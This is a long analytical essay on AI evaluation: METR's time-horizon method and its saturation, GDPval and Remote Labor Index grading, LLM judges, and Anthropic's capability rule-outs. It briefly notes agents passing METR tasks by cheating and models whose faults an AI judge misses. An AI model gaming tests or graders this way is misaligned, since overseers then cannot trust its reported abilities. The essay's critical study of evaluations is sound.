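Opus 5.5's score rises by 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, which is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi. Its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The weight given to each test also matters, because no model leads on all nine. Opus 5.5 is first on three, GPT-6 Astra on two and Kimi on one.

Each new version also makes progress harder to track. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of 110 language models, found version 5 scores for only 15 of them in early November and advises against comparing scores across versions. Artificial Analysis therefore launched a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. It covers models released since November 2022 and, like the ECI, uses item response theory to put them on one scale that stays consistent over time.

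Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. Raising scores is expensive, but knowing which scores are worth raising is harder. Lambert also thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

The Progress Index adds to that work. Older models would score near zero on the hardest new tests, and the newest models score near 100% on many old ones, so the index has to link old and new models through models and tests in between. To keep those links strong, Artificial Analysis will probably have to continue running some tests after dropping them from the main index.

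## METR's time horizon: running out of long tasks

The time people need to do a task provides a scale for AI progress that doesn't depend on any set of benchmark scores. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, records how long its tasks take people, then tests which ones AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Lee reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well, and the 95% range for the 12-hour estimate was 5 to 66 hours.

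A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any 12-hour job.

### From working times to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience and asks them to complete each task as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

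METR's current suite has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short software tasks, some taking only about a second. Another 157 come from HCAST, a broader collection, and five from RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent makes six independent attempts at each task. METR uses both software and staff to find attempts that passed by cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

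METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the task's length, *t*:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic time scale, *p* follows an S-shaped logistic curve, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The formula says that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. The odds are 4 for the 1-hour tasks and 1/4 for the 16-hour tasks:

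h^β = 4 and (h/16)^β = 1/4

Multiplying the two equations gives (h²/16)^β = 1, so *h* is 4 hours. The first equation then becomes 4^β = 4, so *β* is 1. The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 1 hour for this agent.

In a real fit, software finds the *h* and *β* that make the agent's recorded successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. To get a 95% range, METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

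A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite. It added 73 tasks and removed 15 from the original 170, and the number that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most tasks behind the original measurements took 8 hours or less and that METR needed new ones.

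The table gives horizons on version 1.1. The first five rows are from January, before METR corrected a mistake in its software that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
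| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For the first five models, the top of the range is about twice the estimate. For Opus 4.6, it is more than five times the estimate and over twice the length of the longest task. David Rein, who led the work on GPQA and works at METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, called the suite nearly saturated and advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

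The range grows because the curve can't be fitted precisely when a model fails few tasks. Suppose a suite has only 1-hour and 8-hour tasks, and a model solves 90% of the 1-hour ones. The fitted curve puts its horizon at 8 hours if it solves 50% of the 8-hour tasks, 13 hours if it solves 60%, and 30 hours if it solves 70%. With 31 long tasks, each of those 10-point increases takes only about three more successes.

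Opus 4.6 was close to this situation. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, and a curve through both horizons predicts that the model would solve 37% of 30-hour tasks. METR had no tasks long enough to find the length at which the model would nearly always fail.

Claude Mythos Preview had an even longer time horizon. In May 2026 METR added an early version of the model to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The newsletter essay *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the result at roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR could measure.

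Adding a handful of longer tasks would not fix this. If a suite had five tasks above 16 hours and a model solved three of them, the 95% range for its success rate would be about 15% to 95%, so the model might fail most such tasks or solve nearly all of them.

### The price of longer tasks

METR would need about 50 tasks of a given length to measure a success rate near 50% to within 14 percentage points. For 32-hour tasks, two successful human attempts at each would take 3,200 expert hours. At the nearly $100 an hour that GPQA's experts earned, those attempts would cost about $320,000, not counting pay for task design or failed attempts. Timing people on part of the existing suite already took several researcher-years.

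The tasks might not stay useful for long either. On version 1.1, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate it would grow from 12 hours to 32 in six months, so models could succeed at more than half of the new tasks before METR had finished timing people on them.

Besides money, another obstacle is that METR's tasks have to be self-contained, while work that takes a person several days usually depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and knowledge of a particular company. No task in the suite involves going back and forth with a human, according to a list of the method's limits by one of its main authors (METR, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.

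Reusing existing software avoids some of the design work. METR and Epoch AI did this for MirrorCode, in which models reimplement existing programs. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch AI believes would take a human engineer weeks. But models had partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development, and its tasks resembled those in METR's existing suite less than METR had hoped. A model that can rebuild a large program when the target is clear may still struggle with other work of the same length.

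METR has also used small sets of hard tasks. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and evaluated it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such tests can show what a model does on a few difficult problems, but five tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon.

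### Other ways to calculate the 12 hours

When a suite nears saturation, the choice of formula matters more. In March METR (2026) recalculated its results with eleven other curves and several ways of handling the data. These are some of the results for Opus 4.6:

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Assume no failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Use one slope for all models | about 8.3 hours |
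| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The second row tests the formula by counting Opus 4.6's few failures on very short tasks as successes. Its horizon falls by 3 hours, even though its results have improved. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on such tasks, so even a few flatten it, and it then crosses 50% at a much longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can fall steeply and cross 50% at a shorter length.

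Using one slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard method, which gives each model its own slope. With so few long tasks, fitting separate slopes seems to add more noise than information. This is a good reason to prefer the estimate of about 8 hours over the estimate of 12, though 8 hours is still not a firm estimate.

METR considers Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench legitimate, although the model's lower score on private tasks might suggest contamination. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on other optimisation problems too. When METR left out the public tasks, most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, and nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of the five RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25% and 50%,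 so a few tasks had a large influence on the result.

All of these estimates fall within the published range of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one barely does. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried give an estimate below 12 hours, so that figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

Some software engineers suspected the opposite error, that METR had underestimated the models by testing them in its own scaffold rather than in the tools programmers use. METR had also tried two of those tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found no significant difference.

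### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Among the longest tasks, these errors tend to make recorded times too long, because a task is more likely to end up in that group if somebody overestimated it or had a slow day. A model that solves a task whose recorded time is too long gets credit for harder work than it did.

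METR's estimate also depends on whom it times and whether it counts failed attempts. Top engineers at an AI company would probably finish faster than METR's contractors, which would shorten the horizons. Counting failed attempts would lengthen them, because someone who gives up after 10 hours would have needed more than 10 to finish. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

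*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated some of these effects. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The doubling time is more stable because it doesn't change when every horizon is off by the same factor. If every recorded human time is double the true time, every model's horizon is doubled too. A horizon that really rose from 1 hour to 4 then appears to have risen from 2 hours to 8, which is still two doublings.

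The argument fails if the errors are larger for long tasks. Suppose only the times above 8 hours are twice as long as they should be. Correcting them would leave the older models' horizons the same but cut the newest ones by up to half, which removes as much as one doubling from the recent trend. Most of the long tasks have never been timed, so this is a real possibility. ErnestScribbler also had no way to test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would look too short, and correcting for that could make the trend steeper.

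Changing the set of tasks affected the trend more than these reanalyses did. From version 1.0 to 1.1, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

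The long-run growth in time horizons is therefore well established, but its recent pace is less certain. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. Any new model could be far ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it.

Forecasts depend on the shape of the trend as well as its speed. METR found that steady doubling fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later reanalysis, found that four growth curves fit about equally well. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", changing how fast the doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

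The same reanalysis argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long if "80% success" means the average over all tasks of a given length. It argues that METR's figures are closer to the horizon for 80% success on a task of typical difficulty. Suppose a model solves three equally long tasks 99%, 80% and 20% of the time. It solves the typical one 80% of the time, but its average is 66%. It would need shorter tasks to average 80%, so using the average gives a shorter horizon. However, METR's formula has no separate term for tasks that are unusually hard for their length, so its curve should already be close to the average.

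### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR tested public models on a second suite, TH2, with an emphasis on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. The time horizon on tasks with checkable answers kept growing exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months.

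That is a doubling time of about 110 days, which falls between the two version 1.1 estimates of 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024. It therefore supports the fast pace of recent years but doesn't by itself show a further acceleration.

METR relied on estimated difficulty instead of having people complete every new task. This avoids thousands of hours of expert work but makes the scale depend more on judgement. Random errors in the estimates matter less when there are many tasks. A shared error is more serious, and could arise if the estimators consistently misjudge work that takes weeks because they have rarely seen anyone do it under timed conditions. Timing people on a random sample of the longest tasks would help reveal such a bias with much less expert work than timing them on every task.

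Models were weaker on tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

### Tidy tasks and office work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. It objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. It also objects to the tasks, which are all scored automatically and never involve other agents. Very few of them penalize mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences between the tasks and real work.

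METR's own research supports part of the objection. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored much lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Horizons also vary widely between fields. They are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. A model that controls a robot could manage only about two minutes of making coffee.

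The chart does measure something of substance, and Witkin goes too far in denying it. Within three years, models went from completing tasks that take humans minutes to completing tasks of the same kinds that take hours, and no plausible error in the timing could explain that increase. It is harder to say how much of the gain carries over to ordinary work, since no model met the employee standard in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks.

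Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the gap using AI companies' internal data. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at staff tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that the agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's chart and the ECI give horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

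Those multiples imply forecasts of about 9 and 6 hours, both extrapolated from capability scores. The highest 80% horizon Naam shows from METR's tests is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, although the models behind the companies' data may have been newer and stronger.

Part of the remaining gap arises because METR's professionals start a task with no background, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the relevant area could work up to 10 times faster than METR's contractors. If the full factor of 10 applied, a 4-hour METR task would take a company researcher 24 minutes, and most of the difference from OpenAI's 16 minutes would disappear. The factor is probably smaller for many tasks, in which case messiness would have to explain more of the gap.

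Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the charts predict. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give a more mixed picture. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups:

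| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. These estimates use only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures fall well outside the range of those tasks, so the estimates aren't conclusive, but they suggest that Naam's claim of slow progress depends on choosing the 80% level.

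Success rates in company data depend on which work researchers give to agents. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix could move the average even if the agents stayed the same. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, but they are less realistic.

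An agent that fails half the time may still be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot, but some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, so neither source supports handing a model every task below its 50% horizon. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. No public benchmark audited so far has an error rate close to that low.

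### Timing people who work with AI

METR is also trying to measure directly how much faster people work with a better model, using a type of trial called an uplift study. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to minimize the running time of the same script, which fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time.

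The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids several problems with the time horizon. Nobody has to estimate how long the task would take without AI, and the result is a running time, which can keep improving, rather than a pass or a fail. People can also correct the model's mistakes, as they would at work. Random assignment makes it less likely that the Fable 5 group did better because its members were more skilled, though in a small pilot one group can still end up more skilled by chance.

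The speed-up is relative to Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. It also comes from a single optimisation problem, the kind of task on which Opus 4.6 had already done unusually well in METR's suite. The figure doesn't apply to a whole research project. If such work made up a quarter of a project and the rest took as long as before, doing that quarter 1.8 times faster would speed up the project by about 12%.

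A fixed task can also stop being useful once the script approaches the fastest speed the hardware allows, because both groups will end up with nearly the same result. The time needed to match the weaker group then depends on tiny differences in running time, so the measured speed-up becomes unreliable. METR would have to find a new problem, but it could reuse the method without first timing people on hundreds of tasks.

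## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: paid work graded by people

METR scores its tasks mainly with software, but software can't determine whether a floor plan or a sales presentation is good enough to pay for. In the May 2026 essay that called GPQA's format obsolete, Epoch AI advised benchmark designers to give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who still beat the models. It considered benchmarks that do so far from saturated, though they take more time and money to create.

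GDPval, from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, both date from autumn 2025 and use real paid work. Their tasks involve spreadsheets, drawings and audio as well as text, and are harder to grade because people judge the results. The RLI's projects are also longer, taking professionals 29 hours on average, compared with about 7 hours for GDPval's tasks. Both tests use a human professional's work as the standard.

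### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. People in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the result the professional produced. The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation.

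Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the human's and the models' results, which are unlabelled. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the human's.

GPT-4o scored 12.5%, o3 35.2% and GPT-5 39.0%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6%. A model as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. Without ties, two equally skilled workers would each win half the comparisons, and ties count in the model's favour.

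Developers have since reported results on GDPval-AA, a variant from Artificial Analysis in which a language model compares the work that models produce. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* lists Anthropic's figures from June 2026, which give Fable 5 a rating of 1,932, 42 points above the next model. If the ratings follow Arena's formula, the language model would choose Fable 5's work over the next model's 56% of the time. These ratings compare models with each other, so they don't show how often a model's work matches a professional's.

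### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, mostly bought finished work instead of commissioning new tasks. They recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and paid an average of $41 per past project. After several rounds of checks, they kept 240 projects, which had cost clients about $144,000 in total. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, whereas the answers in SWE-bench, which also reused finished work, were already on the web.

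An agent receives the client's brief and input files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. They pass it if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work does and a "reasonable client" would accept it. Small flaws don't matter if the freelancer's version has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but some work met the listed requirements and still fell short of professional standards.

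The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The table combines results from the paper, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for November, the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The last column is calculated from the rates.

| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
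|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety lists 15.8%. One project required a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. Fable 5's 3D model was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone still looked unprofessional.

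Fable 5.2's score is based on 240 projects, which gives it a margin of error of about 6 points, so its lead is far larger than chance would produce. The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months. That fits the past year, but the doubling has to end soon because the score would reach 100% in about four months at that pace.

Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. At launch, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, with a limit of $30. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each result so that the first could revise it. To separate the effect of this setup from that of the new models, the evaluators would have to run an older model in the new setup.

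### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5 won or tied 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval but passed only 1.7% of the RLI's projects. A stricter standard on the RLI can't explain the gap, because GDPval counts work as a loss if it is even slightly worse than the professional's, including work a client would pay for. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review a sample of GPT-5's losses. These reviewers rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and preferred the model's work in another 23%, which leaves about half as acceptable but weaker than the human's. If that sample is typical, about 80% of GPT-5's results on GDPval were usable, so judging GDPval by the RLI's standard would probably widen the gap.

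Most of the difference comes from the kind of work each benchmark tests. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They left content writing out of the RLI because models could already do much of it. Excluding it leaves more room for scores to rise, but makes the automation rate a poor estimate for freelance work as a whole. If the excluded work made up a tenth of the market and models could do all of it, including it would have raised the launch score from 2.5% to about 12%.

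GDPval also makes the work easier by explaining almost everything in its prompts. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

The RLI's projects also require agents to handle many files and specialised programs. A set of architectural drawings has to show the same house from every angle, and an animation has to match its soundtrack. At launch, 35.7% of the agents' results were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files or similar technical faults. Agents often couldn't check how their work looked or sounded. One serious fault is enough for a client to reject a project.

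Task length seems to matter less. On GDPval, models do better on tasks that take people under two hours than on longer ones, as METR's method would predict. On the RLI, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the freelancer's working time, so the Center for AI Safety chose not to calculate time horizons. For example, current models struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

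### What human grading costs

GDPval's graders averaged more than an hour per comparison. At one hour each and the median wages OpenAI used in its own calculations, testing one model takes about 2,000 hours and costs about $94,000, though graders this experienced would probably cost more.

The RLI is much cheaper to grade. Three evaluations of 11.4 minutes for each of 240 projects come to 137 hours, or about $14,000 at $100 an hour. Fable 5's budget allowed up to $36,000 of computing, so grading its work may have cost less than producing it. But the evaluations are short partly because evaluators stop once they find a fatal flaw. Good work will take longer to grade, and at an hour per evaluation, the cost would rise to $72,000.

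Human grading doesn't have to delay results by much. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and the RLI ranking of 10 November included Fable 5.2, so the evaluators probably had early access. But Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says manual evaluation makes it difficult to test new agents often.

Checking also takes up much of the time a model could save at work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the speed-up for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

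speed-up = H/(M + R + (1 − w)H)

Here *H* is the time the professional needs alone (404 minutes on average), *M* the model's time, *R* the review time (109 minutes) and *w* the model's win rate. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than people, so *M* is about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the speed-up is only 1.12 times. The estimate is cautious because people can often repair a result without starting again.

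### Disagreement and taste

Two of GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance if ties were rare. The RLI's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but when nearly all the work fails, evaluators can agree that often by rejecting almost everything. For example, two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. Measuring agreement again on Fable 5.2's work would be more informative, because with a pass rate of 41%, random agreement would be only about 52%.

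The RLI team checked for grading mistakes by reviewing every result that evaluators had passed, plus a random 50 comparisons to look for good work wrongly rejected. They found none, but a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%. Correcting errors at that rate would have more than tripled the launch score.

Graders also respond to style. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files, but graders could still have recognized some models by their writing. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its formatting, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 points, more than half the gap between the two models. Good presentation raises the score, as it does in Arena's blind votes. Clients do pay for presentation,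 but it can also distract a grader from a wrong calculation.

### Replacing the graders with a model

OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than human graders agreed with each other. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and it agreed less with people about the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons would remove most random error but not a consistent preference for one developer's models.

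The Center for AI Safety's LLM judge for the RLI opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The team set its passing threshold so that four earlier models' combined score was about the same as from human evaluators, 3.3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from people. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90.

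These errors are large because so little of the work is good. If the judge accepts all good work and a share *f* of bad work, a model with a true score of *p* gets

p + f(1 − p)

This gives an *f* of about 12% for GPT-5.5 and about 11% for Opus 4.8. Accepting one bad result in eight nearly triples a score of 6%. If *f* stayed at 12%, the judge would raise Fable 5.2's score only from 41% to 48%. An LLM judge could therefore become more useful as models improve, provided it doesn't become easier to fool.

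In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the flaw, and current models are weak at operating such software. The new setup may have made the problem worse. Agents revised their work until an AI critic approved it, so the remaining faults could be mainly ones that another AI would also miss.

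Using the judge alongside human evaluators would save much of the grading work. The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 results, so people could check those 43 and a random sample of the rest. The sample would have to be large enough to estimate how often the judge rejects good work.

### Headroom and trust

Few other benchmarks are as close to the work people pay for as GDPval and the RLI. An optimistic view is that tests like these show there is no benchmark crisis, because the best model still fails 59% of the RLI's projects and GDPval can replace its human baseline with a stronger model when necessary. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that the rate of improvement on such tests can help people judge whether AI is gaining economically useful skills faster than workers find new advantages.

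But the headroom is shrinking quickly. The best published RLI score was about 4% when Epoch AI wrote its essay in May, and ten times as high six months later. The highest achievable RLI score is probably below 100%, since a second competent freelancer wouldn't satisfy every client either. On GDPval, disagreement between graders also limits the score. If each grader had the same chance of picking the better result, an agreement rate of 71% would mean they were right about 82% of the time, so a model that was always slightly better than the human would score about 82%.

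A large developer can easily afford to spend $100,000 testing a major model, but a university or a small evaluator may not be able to. GDPval-AA still reflects the pressure to save money. It is easier to run on every new model, but its judge may share the biases of OpenAI's grader.

Trust is a bigger problem for the RLI because Scale AI runs the evaluations and outsiders can't inspect most of the projects. Epoch AI has begun to review benchmarks and label them as verified or flawed where it has enough information (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It labels the RLI "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

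Employers can also test models on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on 11 of its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Fable 5.2 had just passed 99 freelance projects but still fell short of the standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Eleven tasks are too few to rank similar models, but Epoch AI knows what work it would have accepted from a colleague.

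## Anthropic's capability thresholds: tests that no longer rule out danger

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure how much work a model can do. Before a release, developers also try to show what a model can't do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or take over the work of AI researchers. In a rule-out, they use a low or failing test result as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic relied on rule-outs until its models began to pass the tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic based its decision on automated AI research mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

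### How a rule-out works

The developer names a dangerous capability and designs tests that are easier than the real task. A model that could do the real task should pass them, so a model that fails probably lacks the capability. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has the capability, because it may be able to do only the easier version.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. A model that has it would pass the test 95% of the time, and one that lacks it would pass 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the chance to

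0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.7%

A pass raises the chance that a model has the dangerous capability from 10% to about 35%. But if models improve until even those without the capability pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%. The developer then loses its evidence that the model is safe without gaining evidence that it is dangerous.

Ruling out a capability also assumes that the test drew out the model's best performance. Anthropic therefore runs each of its AI research tests 30 times and usually reports the highest score, not the average. Even a model that fails all 30 attempts could have a true success rate of nearly 10%, since a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Someone running thousands of agents could make far more than 30 attempts.

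### The tests that Opus 4.6 passed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) links safeguards to capability thresholds. In February 2026, the next threshold for AI research was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The table shows the main tests from the Opus 4.6 system card. The last column gives the expert working time that Anthropic considers equivalent to the threshold.

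| Task | Threshold | Best result | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level computing code | 100× | 427× | 1 to 8 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot | 12 | 22.0 | 4 hours |
| Build a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | error of 5.3 or less | error of 5.86 | not given |
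| Write a compiler for an unusual programming language | 90% of complex tests | 65.8% | 40 hours |
| Carry out small research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 | not given |

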